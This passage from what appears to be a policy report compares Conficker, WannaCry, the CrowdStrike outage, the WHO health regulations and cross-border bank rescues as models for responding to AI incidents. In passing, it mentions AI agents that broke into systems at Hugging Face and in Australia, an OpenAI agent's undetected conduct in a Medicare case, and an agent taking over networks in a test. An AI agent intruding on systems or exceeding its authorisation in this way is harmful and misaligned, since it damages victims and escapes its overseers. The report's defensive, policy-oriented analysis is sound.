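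The March version was a direct response to the group. It spread its 50,000 daily addresses across 110 top-level domains, 103 of which belonged to countries or territories, according to SecurityWeek. Most of those registries had no formal relationship with ICANN. ICANN's staff used whatever contacts they had, some of which were out of date or led to people with no authority to act. Some registries wanted a court order, but the list changed every day, so even a one-day delay could spoil the response. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. Most still agreed within a few weeks.

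The Rendon Group states that the volunteers blocked every address on 1 April. This is hard to reconcile with its own remark that a few registries thought the request would break their national laws. The malware's author didn't need to register addresses in any case, because the March version also let infected computers pass updates directly to each other. A week after 1 April, the author used this channel to install software that frightened people into buying fake virus protection.

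Earlier in March, human error had left a few addresses unregistered, which allowed some computers to upgrade to the more dangerous version. Volunteers with full-time jobs were checking the lists, and several told the Rendon Group that two or three paid staff would have helped. The mailing list had grown to at least 300 people, too many to make decisions together, and some members worried that the worm's author might be among them. The group then divided into smaller teams, which nearly everyone interviewed thought was necessary and some wished had happened sooner.

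The group's worst failure was in cleaning up infected computers. A year after the outbreak, between five and thirteen million still carried the first two versions of Conficker. Because the group had contained the worm without removing it, the registries had to keep blocking addresses for as long as the infections lasted, and some later refused to keep doing so for the March version.

US-CERT joined about sixteen weeks after the worm appeared. The FBI was in Atlanta, the government had funded SRI's analysis of the worm, and the original CERT at Carnegie Mellon had approached the operator of .biz for help in January. One member nonetheless described the American government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", which is unfair to some officials. But several members complained that they gave the government information and got little back, and that officials had presented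 their research in classified briefings without crediting them.

The group believes it prevented a major attack. It made the work of Conficker's author harder, but nobody knows what the author had planned, and a few researchers suspected that Conficker was a diversion or a test. The clearer achievement is that competing companies and dozens of foreign registries acted together within weeks, mostly without any legal obligation.

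### WannaCry, 12 May 2017

WannaCry moved far faster. It was ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment, and it spread by itself through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already released a fix for. Within a day it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was among the worst-hit organisations, although the attackers had not singled it out.

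The worm stopped spreading because Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher on a week's leave, registered a web address. Hutchins, writing as MalwareTech (2017) in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*, explains that the program first tried to contact a long, meaningless address that nobody owned. It shut down if it received an answer and locked the computer's files if it didn't. He routinely registered such addresses when he studied new malware, and didn't know that registering this one would stop the worm.

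His employer's chief executive, Salim Neino, told the US Congress that the discovery came at about 10 a.m. Eastern time, or 3 p.m. in Britain (*Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino*, 2017). The NHS times below come from *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor.

| British time | Outside the NHS | In the NHS |
|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. | The first infected computers try to contact the address. | The attack begins during the morning. |
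| 2.30 p.m. | Hutchins comes home from lunch and sees reports of NHS systems failing. | |
| About 3 p.m. | He registers the address, and the spread stops. | |
| 4 p.m. | | NHS England declares a major incident. |
| About 6.30 p.m. | A colleague tells him, wrongly, that registering the address locked everyone's files. He tests the program and finds the opposite. | |
| 6.45 p.m. | | NHS England takes over as the single point of coordination. |

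For more than three hours nobody, including Hutchins, knew that the worm had stopped spreading. The National Audit Office dates the activation of this "kill switch" to the evening, when people understood what had happened. According to the two first-hand accounts, NHS England declared its major incident about an hour after the spread ended.

Several organisations helped Hutchins. He had been watching a British platform for sharing threat information, and he credits the National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) sharing programme with helping to identify the malware. The NCSC also made sure that defenders didn't mistake his servers for the criminals'. A network that blocked the address would have switched the ransomware back on for its own computers. The FBI and Shadowserver, a non-profit security organisation, worked through the night with him to notify victims outside Britain.

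Researchers routinely register addresses like the one that served as WannaCry's kill switch, and according to Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017), somebody was bound to register this one. Hutchins perhaps did so only hours before someone else would have, but WannaCry was spreading so fast that those hours mattered a lot. Neino estimated that it had reached one to two million systems before the switch worked, several times the usual figure. Neino's company then had to defend the address against attackers who tried to knock it offline. Three days after the outbreak, a version with a different address appeared, and researchers at a security company registered that one too (Check Point Research, *WannaCry*, 2017).

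During the WannaCry attack, EU member states exchanged information about an incident through the new CSIRTs Network for the first time, according to a Commission note in the Council of the EU's *Cybersecurity* (2017). ENISA's *WannaCry Ransomware* (2017) describes a task force that assessed the situation, followed newly agreed procedures and reported to the Commission. National experts issued warnings over the weekend, but ENISA had no weekend cover. Its director said afterwards that it would be good to have staff available around the clock, according to Euractiv's *EU cybersecurity agency seeks funds and power to police attacks*.

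Inside the NHS, people struggled to work out who was in charge. The health department had a plan for a cyber attack but had never tested it locally, so hospitals reported the attack to different bodies, including local police. Many could not send or receive email, either because of the ransomware or because they had shut their systems down. Staff used WhatsApp on their own phones instead, which worked well.

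The ransomware locked computers at 34 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run the hospitals. Another 46 reported disruption but no infection. Some of these had decided themselves to disconnect email and other systems because central advice had not come early enough. In the four-country example, D's hospitals must decide whether to disconnect in the first hour. The NHS's experience suggests that many will do so without prompt advice, and that disconnecting may disrupt more hospitals than the attack does.

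Chatham House treats WannaCry as a success for informal, expert-led coordination, but notes that the crisis was limited enough for this to work. The fix was simple, and most organisations could have protected themselves beforehand. Neino was gloomier. He said the largest success of the response was that the FBI and the NCSC passed on his company's information, but that nobody had communicated a clear course of action. He thought the response could have broken down completely without a repair or a kill switch.

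### The CrowdStrike outage, 19 July 2024

In the third case there was no attacker, and the company responsible was known almost at once. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on a Friday, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then the update had disabled about 8.5 million computers, Microsoft estimated. It had also grounded flights and disrupted hospitals in many countries.

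Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it. Most computers that had crashed could not start properly to download the correction, so technicians had to visit many of them and delete a file by hand. Six days later, CrowdStrike reported that 97 per cent of its Windows installations were running again.

National CERTs had little to investigate. They passed on CrowdStrike's instructions and warned of criminals offering fake repairs. This was useful, but only CrowdStrike could withdraw the update, and only the victims' own staff could reach the machines.

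The CrowdStrike outage is probably the closest of the three cases to a fault in an AI model that its developer runs on its own computers. A developer that realises what is happening could halt such a model as fast as CrowdStrike withdrew its update, but the hospitals in D would still need days to recover. The outage is also a best case for identifying the source, because CrowdStrike's customers could see whose software had failed, whereas OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents at Hugging Face.

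### Are informal networks faster than treaties?

Supporters often say that these networks can act while governments are still negotiating. The cases partly support this. Hutchins didn't need anyone's permission to register an address, and the Conficker group persuaded most of the world's registries to cooperate faster than governments could have negotiated a treaty.

But none of the cases allows a comparison between an informal response and a treaty procedure for the same task, so they cannot show which is faster. The informal networks were also sometimes slow. The Conficker volunteers took 68 days to set up a common mailing list. Their quickest results depended on domain names, which are unusual in that anyone can buy an unused one and registries can block one without entering anybody's computer. The volunteers achieved little when they needed reluctant owners to act, for example to clean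 up infected machines.

CERTs also lack the power to enforce their warnings. NHS Digital, which handled the health service's computer security, sent critical alerts in March and April 2017 telling hospitals to install the patch that would have stopped WannaCry. It had also inspected 88 trusts, all of which failed, but it could not order any of them to act. A CERT is in an even weaker position when it asks a foreign cloud provider to suspend a customer.

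Capacity also varies by region. Dominioni and Hinkel found that in August 2025, 96 per cent of European states had a national team, compared with 87 per cent in Asia, 71 per cent in the Americas, 59 per cent in Africa and 43 per cent in Oceania. Even where a team exists, it may have few staff, old tools or nobody who speaks the caller's language. If an incident runs through servers in a country without a working team, responders elsewhere have no obvious place to send a request.

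Politics can stop response teams from cooperating at all. States have agreed in UN talks, though only as a voluntary norm, that exchanges between national teams matter, and a 2021 report by a UN group of government experts urged states not to politicise the teams. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FIRST suspended its member teams from Russia and Belarus. China's help against Conficker is evidence that rivals can cooperate on a narrow technical request, but that was in 2009, when its relations with the United States were much better. Several Conficker volunteers thought the American government should support such groups more than lead them, because its leadership would complicate and politicise international cooperation.

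Intelligence agencies may have the most useful information but the least freedom to share it. One of the Conficker volunteers said that the US Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) had no system for labelling information as shareable with outsiders. WannaCry spread with the help of a leaked NSA tool that exploited a flaw the agency had kept secret for its own use. A national CERT that belongs to an intelligence service, as Britain's does, may learn more than a civilian one, but Dominioni and Hinkel report that close ties to security services make other teams less willing to trust it.

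A treaty could oblige states to keep a staffed contact point and to answer within a set time, which would have helped ICANN in March 2009, but it would not remove all of these obstacles. Piscitello similarly recommended formal channels alongside the voluntary ones, warning that relying only on formal structures might exclude some people for political, legal or personal reasons.

### The networks in 2025 and 2026

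FIRST is growing, but one of its most important members has shrunk. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which absorbed US-CERT, lost about a third of its staff during 2025, falling from roughly 3,400 people to 2,400. That year the White House also proposed cutting its budget by nearly half a billion dollars. In September 2025, the federal government stopped funding the centre that shares cyber warnings among American state and local governments. When experienced people leave, foreign teams lose capacity and often the contacts they would have called.

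The national teams' annual technical meeting, held in Denver in the summer of 2026, focused on responding to incidents in the age of AI, according to Montenegro's Cybersecurity Agency (2026). Chatham House has suggested building expert networks for AI crises, modelled on those in cybersecurity.

CERTs appear to have had only a minor role in the agent break-ins of 2026. Thailand's team, for example, relayed Hugging Face's disclosure. According to the public record, companies rather than CERTs identified the agents, both at Hugging Face and in the Australian case.

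CERTs could plausibly do more in a future case. They already know how to trace malicious traffic to a provider, reach that provider's security staff and warn other likely victims. They can do all this without knowing that an AI agent is responsible, so D's CERT could begin at hour 1. But they lack a reliable way to find out whose model is behind the traffic, and the means to stop it. In 2017, anyone who noticed WannaCry's unregistered address could have curbed its spread by buying the address for a few dollars. Outsiders have no similar way to stop an agent running on a developer's servers, so the CERT must persuade the developer to act.

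## What do the International Health Regulations show about raising an alarm early?

Computer emergency response teams mostly warn each other by choice, but almost every country has accepted a legal duty to warn others about disease. That duty comes from the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's (WHO) binding rules on outbreaks that may cross borders. The Regulations have given governments a standing network of contacts and a common test for when to use it. They have not stopped countries from punishing others that report promptly, or made governments act once WHO has raised the alarm.

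Earlier versions of the International Health Regulations covered only a few named diseases. WHO's member states rewrote the regulations after the 2003 epidemic of SARS, a new respiratory disease that had spread in China for about three months before China reported it. The version they adopted in 2005 covers any event that could harm health across borders, and a country must report such an event even if it does not know the cause.

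### From a local report to a worldwide alert

The current text of WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* requires each country to name a focal point that WHO can reach at any hour, and WHO must keep its own contact points available at all hours too. The focal point sends urgent messages abroad and collects information from hospitals, ports and ministries at home. Countries confirm their contact details every year, and WHO gives the full list to all of them. ICANN had no such list for many of the registries it needed to reach during the Conficker outbreak.

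Under the Regulations' annex on the capacities each country must build, national authorities should be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours. The article on notification sets no deadline for the assessment, although Russia, Malaysia, India, New Zealand and the United States proposed adding one of 48 hours, according to a WHO compilation (2023). The deadline for notifying WHO runs from the end of the assessment, so a government can delay notification by prolonging the assessment.

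Officials assess an event by asking four questions, set out in Annex 2:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. The event only has to be a possible emergency, not a confirmed one.

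Countries must always report four diseases, without first working through the four questions: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS and any human influenza of a new subtype. WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* provides case definitions for them. A short list like this spares officials a difficult judgement under pressure, and some proposed criteria for escalating AI incidents take the same approach. Ebola is not on the list, but officials must always assess it using the four questions.

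After the first message, the country keeps sending WHO what it learns, including case numbers and laboratory results, and says what help it needs. If it has too little information to answer the questions, it should still consult WHO. WHO generally doesn't share these messages with other governments until it has declared an emergency or confirmed international spread, though it can share them earlier if, for example, the country cannot control the outbreak. This confidentiality is meant to reduce the harm a country risks by reporting early.

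WHO can also act on unofficial reports, such as news stories or doctors' posts online. It must first ask the country concerned to verify them, and the country has 24 hours to reply with whatever information it has. If the country turns down WHO's offer of help and the risk is serious enough, WHO can tell other governments what it knows. Countries that detect an imported case should also inform WHO within 24 hours where practicable, so a government considering silence has to allow for the chance that another country or an unofficial source may report first.

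WHO's Director-General alone decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The term means an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected country and takes advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts, chosen for each event. If the country disagrees that there is an emergency, the two sides have 48 hours to reach a consensus before the matter goes to the committee. The country can put its case to the committee but cannot ask to postpone the meeting.

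A declaration leads to temporary recommendations, which the Regulations define as "non-binding advice". Countries may take stricter measures than WHO recommends, including refusing travellers, if they have scientific grounds and no less restrictive measure would work. Within 48 hours, they must explain to WHO any measure that seriously interferes with travel or trade. WHO can ask them to reconsider but cannot overrule them.

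### How long the alarm has taken

The time between the first signal and the declaration has varied from less than two weeks to almost five months.

| Outbreak | First signal to WHO | Laboratory identifies the cause | Declaration | Days from signal to declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 12 April 2009 | 23 April | 25 April | 13 |
| Ebola, West Africa | 13 March 2014 | 22 March | 8 August | 148 |
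| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 7 January | 30 January | 30 |
| Ebola, DR Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 15 May | 17 May | 12 |

These intervals leave out the time before anyone alerted WHO. In West Africa, the first known patient had died in December 2013.

WHO first used the emergency power in 2009, for H1N1 influenza. Mexico reported an outbreak of respiratory illness in the state of Veracruz on 12 April, and the United States separately found a new influenza virus in two children in California. Two days after laboratory tests linked the Mexican cases to the same virus, the Emergency Committee met and Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared an emergency. The virus proved milder than many had feared, and some European politicians accused WHO of exaggerating the danger. A review chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found in 2011 that the Regulations had left the world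 better prepared and that WHO had performed well in many ways. Among other things, it criticized WHO for keeping the committee members' names secret.

Five years later, Chan waited 139 days after a laboratory had confirmed Ebola in Guinea before declaring an emergency. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières had warned in June 2014 that the epidemic was out of control. Internal WHO emails made public in 2015 showed that officials worried a declaration would anger the affected governments and damage their economies. About 960 people had died by the time Chan made the declaration, and the epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000.

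A panel chaired by Barbara Stocking concluded in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable. It called for WHO's leaders to act more independently and courageously, and for an intermediate level of alert so that WHO could warn the world without declaring a full emergency. The accusations of 2009 may also have made WHO more cautious in 2014, though nobody can measure their effect.

The first signal of COVID-19 was a public notice from Wuhan's health commission, which WHO's office in China found on 31 December 2019. WHO asked China for verification the next day. China replied on 3 January, missing the 24-hour deadline. On 22 January the Emergency Committee met and split almost evenly over whether the outbreak was an international emergency. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Chan's successor, asked it to meet again the next day, and it split again. Several members thought it was too early to declare an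 emergency, because few cases had appeared outside China and because the Regulations allowed only a full declaration or none.

Tedros could legally have declared an emergency anyway, but he waited and declared one on 30 January, after a further meeting. Confirmed cases rose from about 580 to about 7,800 in the week he waited.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency declaration by 22 January. It was more critical of the many governments that waited through February and began to act only after WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, a term that then had no legal force under the Regulations. The committee's split delayed the declaration by eight days, which probably mattered less than the weeks governments lost after it.

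Chatham House treats the response to COVID-19 as a failure that governments must avoid repeating in an AI crisis. WHO had no means of enforcement and had been weakened before the pandemic. Disputes over the origin of the virus and the standing of experts also stopped governments from forming a shared view of the threat. An AI incident could easily produce similar disputes, especially if the AI agents involved came from a rival state.

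### The penalty for reporting first

South Africa told WHO on 24 November 2021 that its scientists had found a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, which WHO named Omicron two days later. On 25 November the UK announced that it was suspending flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries. The EU and the United States soon imposed their own restrictions. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the restrictions amounted to punishing the country for its skill in detecting variants.

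Omicron had already spread abroad before South Africa reported it. Dutch scientists later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November. The bans may still have slowed its arrival in some places, but they applied to the countries that had looked for it. South African scientists also warned that the bans could delay deliveries of the chemicals needed to study the variant. The UK lifted its restrictions in mid-December and the United States did so at the end of the month.

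A government that reports a suspicious cluster of illness bears this cost immediately, while other countries get most of the benefit. Many such clusters turn out to be harmless, so waiting is tempting. If a cluster is harmless, a government that stayed silent will have protected its tourism and exports, and nobody will know. A minister can think each day's delay is reasonable, even if the delays add up to a disaster.

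Fear of travel and trade restrictions can also affect those who decide whether to raise the alarm. In June 2019, when an Ebola outbreak in eastern DR Congo reached Uganda, the Emergency Committee advised for the third time against declaring an emergency. Its members thought that a declaration would gain little and that any resulting restrictions could harm the response. WHO declared an emergency a month later. Under Annex 2, a risk of such restrictions counts in favour of notifying, although in practice it is one of the strongest reasons not to.

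The usual reply is that early notice also brings help, because a country that reports can receive money, laboratory support and specialists while an outbreak is still small. Staying silent may not protect it for long either, because travellers carry the disease to countries that have their own laboratories and must also inform WHO. A country found out this way faces the same bans, with a larger outbreak and less goodwill.

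This reply is most convincing for countries that need outside help. South Africa already had excellent laboratories in 2021 and received little from outside to make up for the flight bans.

### The 2024 amendments and the American exit

After COVID-19, WHO's member states considered more than 300 proposed changes to the Regulations. They adopted a much smaller package in June 2024, which took effect on 19 September 2025. It requires each country to have an authority that coordinates how it carries out the Regulations at home, and it makes WHO responsible for removing barriers to fair access to vaccines and other supplies during an emergency. It also sets up a mechanism to help poorer countries find funding, although not the new fund that many of them had wanted. If the promises on access and funding are kept, countries will gain more from reporting.

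The package also created a "pandemic emergency", a level above the existing one. The Director-General can declare it when an infectious disease is, or is at high risk of, spreading widely, overwhelming health systems, and causing serious social or economic disruption. The disease must also require rapid international action across whole governments.

The new level wouldn't have settled the argument of January 2020. The committee members who hesitated wanted something milder than a full declaration, as the Stocking panel had in 2015. Governments considered an "early action alert" for events below the emergency threshold and rejected it. The new level lets WHO say that an emergency has become worse, but it doesn't add a way to issue an early warning.

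Eleven countries rejected the amendments, including Germany, Canada and Brazil. Seven did so only because their parliaments had to approve new international obligations first, and they are expected to accept later. The United States, Italy, Argentina and Israel had political objections, mainly about sovereignty. The United States announced its rejection in July 2025, although it had itself proposed a large package of amendments in 2022. The sovereignty objection seems weak for emergency measures, since WHO's recommendations remain non-binding.

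The United States then left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. Countries outside WHO can be parties to the Regulations, but the text does not directly address what happens when a member leaves. Anyone proposing similar rules for AI has to account for this, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies.

### The Ebola emergency of 2026

The amended Regulations had their first serious test within eight months. On 5 May 2026, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in a mining area of Ituri province, in eastern DR Congo, where four health workers had died within four days. The first known patient had developed symptoms on 24 April, and laboratory tests confirmed the cause on 15 May (WHO, 2026). It was Bundibugyo virus, a rare type of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment.

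The virus had spread undetected because local laboratories were testing for a more common type of Ebola and getting negative results, according to AP's *Congo reports sharp rise in Ebola cases* (2026). Fighting in the region also restricted the movement of investigators and samples.

Tedros declared an emergency on 17 May, two days after the confirmation. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), he listed only ten confirmed cases but 246 suspected cases in Ituri. He argued that the real outbreak was probably much larger, because eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive and two travellers with no apparent link to each other had fallen ill in Uganda's capital. He judged that the outbreak did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency.

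The Director-General made the declaration after consulting both countries' health ministers but before convening an Emergency Committee. In remarks on 20 May published by WHO (2026), he said that no Director-General had done this before. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him. The formal paperwork was also unfinished, as the outbreak notice reporting the declaration said that WHO was still following up with the two focal points on the official notification.

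Tedros thanked both governments for their "frankness" and advised all countries against closing borders or restricting travel and trade. The next day, the United States barred certain non-citizens who had been in DR Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days, although WHO had listed no cases in South Sudan. *What Travelers Need to Know About Returning to the United States* (2026), guidance from the US public health agency CDC, describes the order. The United States extended the ban to permanent residents on 22 May, according to the Sunday Times' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026).

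Other restrictions followed. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that Canada had suspended visas, that Rwanda had refused entry to foreigners who had recently travelled through DR Congo, and that Tedros had asked governments to reconsider. The Dutch airline KLM stopped flying to Uganda because some countries' rules also applied to its crews (Polity, *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises*, 2026). DR Congo's health minister called the bans "discriminatory" but admitted that his country's first response had been inadequate (The Washington Times, 2026). Uganda also complained about the restrictions (The Standard, *Uganda slams unfair Ebola air travel restrictions*, 2026), although it had closed its border with DR Congo to most travellers against WHO's advice (DW).

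WHO also moved quickly to help, and by 20 May it had sent staff and equipment and approved $3.9 million from its emergency fund. That sum is small compared with the cost of lost flights and trade, but the help was useful to countries facing a disease with no vaccine.

The two countries' results were very different. In WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), the committee praised Uganda's rapid control of the outbreak. Uganda had by then found no new cases since 16 July. In DR Congo, the outbreak had passed 5,000 confirmed cases by mid-August, and Tedros said the outbreak had "a big head start", according to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026). By 17 November there were more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, according to WHO (2026).

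WHO could hardly have declared the emergency much faster once it knew the cause, but by then the virus had been spreading for at least three weeks. Uganda, which was warned early and had few cases to trace, was still able to contain it. Its border closure and its experience with Ebola may also have helped. The comparison suggests that declaring an AI incident quickly is of limited use if detection is slow. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about 54 days to discover what its agent had done, and no international alarm could have started before then.

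### What would still work within hours

The deadlines in the Regulations suit diseases that take days to pass from one person to the next. Someone infected with Bundibugyo virus falls ill after 2 to 21 days and usually cannot infect others before then, which gives health workers time to find that person's contacts. AI agents can spread without such a delay. A country that took 48 hours to assess an incident and another 24 to notify would meet the Regulations' deadlines. In those 72 hours, an agent working at GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace in the Zero Energy test could take over four networks one after another.

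In the four-country example, every event in the table would be over before D had to tell anyone. The 24 hours allowed for answering a request for verification would also be too long, since C could wait until the next day to acknowledge D's message. A rule for AI agents would need either a limit of an hour or less for a first message or a requirement to notify at once, as in the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents.

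An expert committee is also too slow to make the first decision. In 2026 the IHR Emergency Committee met within two days of the declaration, which was fast by WHO's standards, and WHO published the temporary recommendations on 22 May (WHO, *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). Tedros issued the declaration and his first advice together, before the committee met. In an AI incident, one official with the authority to raise the alarm could do so within hours, and a committee could review the decision afterwards. The official would need a deputy for nights and weekends.

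The focal points would be just as useful in a faster incident, since both C and, in the Medicare case, Australia lost time because nobody was watching the inboxes. But the value of such a network depends on regular use, because a duty officer who has never received an AI incident report may not know what to do with one that arrives overnight.

The regulations' simple questions would also work for AI incidents. At hour 1, several hospitals in D are failing together, which is both serious and unusual. Those two yes answers would be enough for D to notify other countries without knowing that AI was involved. But ordinary ransomware at several hospitals would meet the same test, so the network would carry many alarms unrelated to AI agents. That is probably acceptable for a first message between duty officers, but it would be less so if each message automatically led to a public declaration.

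WHO's right to use unofficial reports may be even more useful for AI than for disease, because the first evidence may come from a victim or an outside researcher, as it did at Hugging Face. An international body with the same right could ask every likely home authority to reply within an hour, although those authorities would still need answers from their developers.

The penalty for reporting an AI incident would fall differently than in an epidemic, where the country with the patients usually needs help and also looks like a danger to others. In the four-country example, those roles are split between D and A. D needs help and has relatively little to lose by asking for it. A and its company hold the most useful information, but they need little from abroad and could face lawsuits, lost customers and restrictions on the model if they come forward. Promising help, which encourages poor countries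 to report outbreaks, would therefore do little to encourage A. Confidential first messages might help more, as might an understanding that host authorities will not restrict a company's other services merely because it reported promptly. Governments would find that understanding hard to honour if patients were dying, and the travel bans of 2021 and 2026 suggest that they often put their own protection first.

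## How have financial authorities acted together within a weekend?

Under the International Health Regulations, WHO can raise an alarm but cannot make governments act on it. Financial authorities have stronger powers. Supervisors can close banks, central banks can lend to them, and ministers can push through their sale. Authorities in several countries have sometimes done these things together within a day or two. They were fastest when they had prepared the decision beforehand and no country's taxpayers stood to lose much. When one country had to bear losses from another, cooperation often broke down.

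Most of these decisions fell on a weekend because a failing bank loses money fastest while markets and branches are open. If the authorities wait for the close of business on Friday, they have until the first Asian markets open, late on Sunday European time, to find and announce a solution.

### What supervisors and central banks agree in advance

An international bank has a home supervisor where it is based and host supervisors in the other countries where it operates. This division of work goes back to 1974, when the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt at the end of their working day. Other banks had already paid Herstatt in Germany and were waiting for dollars in New York, where it was still morning. The central banks of the largest economies then set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which agreed in 1975 on what home and host supervisors should each do. Supervisors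 now sign agreements to share information, and those responsible for the same bank meet regularly as a "college".

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments added arrangements for emergencies. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) describes them in *2023 Bank Failures* (2023). The FSB coordinates national financial authorities but cannot bind them. Its standards, which the G20 endorsed in 2011, call for a crisis management group for each of the world's most important banks. The bank's home authority and main host authorities sign an agreement on who will do what and how they will share information, both before and during a failure.

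The group also prepares a resolution plan. Resolution means managing a bank's failure so that its essential services continue and its shareholders and creditors, rather than taxpayers, bear the losses. The usual method for a global bank is a bail-in, in which the authority wipes out the shareholders and turns some of the bank's debt into new shares. The home authority generally does this once, at the parent company, and the host authorities let the bank's local businesses stay open.

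Central banks have a separate tool, the swap line. Many banks outside the United States owe large sums in dollars, which their own central banks cannot create. Through a swap line, the US Federal Reserve gives a foreign central bank dollars in exchange for that bank's currency at the day's market rate. The two central banks agree to reverse the exchange at the same rate on a fixed date, usually one day to three months later. The foreign central bank pays interest, lends the dollars to its own commercial banks and bears the loss if one of them fails. The Federal Reserve therefore doesn't have to judge whether a French or Japanese bank is sound.

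### BCCI, 5 July 1991

Supervisors closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in an afternoon, after failing for years to find out what was happening inside it. The bank had two main companies, one in Luxembourg and one in the Cayman Islands, but did little business in either place and had branches and affiliates in more than 60 other countries. Anthony Nelson, a British Treasury minister, told Parliament that BCCI had deliberately played regulators off against each other to find the lightest supervision (Hansard, 1992).

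No supervisor could see the whole bank. Some supervisors eventually formed a college, but it had no leader responsible for the entire group. Terence Higgins, a member of Parliament, argued in the same debate that the losses would have been far smaller if the authorities had refused this arrangement and insisted on a single lead regulator. Nelson replied that it had been difficult for any one authority to take on the task. The full scale of the fraud began to emerge only after one firm, Price Waterhouse, took over auditing the bank worldwide and the college started to meet.

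Regulators closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) at 1.15 p.m. on Friday 5 July 1991, according to MEED's *Big bills still to be paid*. It then had about $20 billion in assets on paper. Three days later, MEES's *Action by Regulatory Authorities Marks the End for BCC Group* (1991) described a coordinated move to freeze those assets. The Independent reported that the Bank of England had ended a rescue plan financed by the government of Abu Dhabi, the majority shareholder.

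Abu Dhabi complained that nobody had warned it. But the supervisors had good reason to tell few people, because a rumour would have made depositors, and perhaps the fraudsters, rush to withdraw their money. The coordination was also incomplete. Hong Kong officials first described BCCI's Hong Kong subsidiary as sound, then closed it the following Monday.

It is harder to say whether faster action would have saved depositors. Nelson argued that people lose money whenever a bank closes, and that an earlier closure might have hurt more of them because BCCI held more deposits earlier on. Lord Justice Bingham, who led the official inquiry, thought one could only speculate, but he criticised the Bank of England for not pursuing the truth about BCCI rigorously enough. He thought the most important lesson was that governments should outlaw group structures that hide a bank's business from its supervisors.

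The Basel Committee then required every bank with foreign branches to have a home supervisor able to oversee the whole group. According to Leighton's *Rounding up the black sheep*, BCCI's collapse also gave much of the impetus for later rules on cooperation between home and host supervisors. In the four-country example, A, B, C and D are in a similar position to BCCI's supervisors because each sees only the part of the incident on its own territory, although nobody has hidden anything on purpose.

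### Lehman and Fortis, 2008

On the evening of Friday 12 September 2008, American officials called the heads of the largest Wall Street firms to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and asked them to help save Lehman Brothers, the country's fourth-largest investment bank, before Monday. By Sunday morning they had mostly agreed on a deal in which the British bank Barclays would buy Lehman and the other firms would help finance property assets that Barclays didn't want.

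For Barclays to buy Lehman, somebody had to guarantee Lehman's trades between the announcement and the completion of the purchase, or other firms would have stopped trading with it on Monday. Under British listing rules, Barclays needed a shareholder vote before giving such a guarantee, which would have taken weeks. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's bank supervisor, would not waive the requirement. Alistair Darling, the British finance minister, did not want British taxpayers to end up responsible for an American bank's losses. The US government would not provide the guarantee either, and the Federal Reserve maintained that it had no legal power to do so. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday 15 September.

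American officials later said that the British objection had surprised them at the last moment, while British officials said they had raised the difficulty earlier in the weekend. Both groups were defending their own conduct, and the disagreement may never be settled. Either way, the American plan depended on a foreign approval the Americans did not have, and nobody had arranged beforehand how to obtain it in two days.

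Cooperation worsened after Lehman's bankruptcy. The bank had collected its cash in New York each night, and the administrators of its London business complained that about $8 billion had left just before it failed. Authorities in Germany and Japan froze the assets of Lehman's companies in their countries to protect local creditors. Each freeze was reasonable for the country that imposed it, but together they made the bank harder to wind up.

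Two weeks later, Fortis needed a rescue. The Belgian-Dutch bank and insurer had overstretched itself in 2007 by paying about €24 billion for its part of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. On Sunday 28 September, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to put in €11.2 billion, after talks in Brussels that the president of the European Central Bank (ECB) also attended. They divided the rescue along national lines, with Belgium to contribute €4.7 billion, the Netherlands €4 billion and Luxembourg €2.5 billion, each for a stake in the Fortis bank on its own territory.

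The joint rescue of Fortis lasted five days. The bank kept losing funds, and on Friday 3 October the Dutch government, which had not yet paid its share of the rescue, bought the Dutch businesses outright for €16.8 billion. That weekend Belgium arranged to sell most of what remained to BNP Paribas of France. Shareholders sued, and in December a Brussels court suspended the sale. The Belgian prime minister, Yves Leterme, resigned over allegations that his staff had tried to influence the judges.

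The Dutch and Belgian supervisors had known each other for years and had shared information about Fortis, but they disagreed about how urgent the problem was. They also had not agreed in advance how to divide the losses. Both halves of the bank stayed open after the split and depositors kept their money, so the Dutch government could argue that it worked. But the countries needed a second weekend to arrange the split, and Belgium had to quickly find a buyer for a bank that had just lost its Dutch half.

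### Cutting rates and lending dollars

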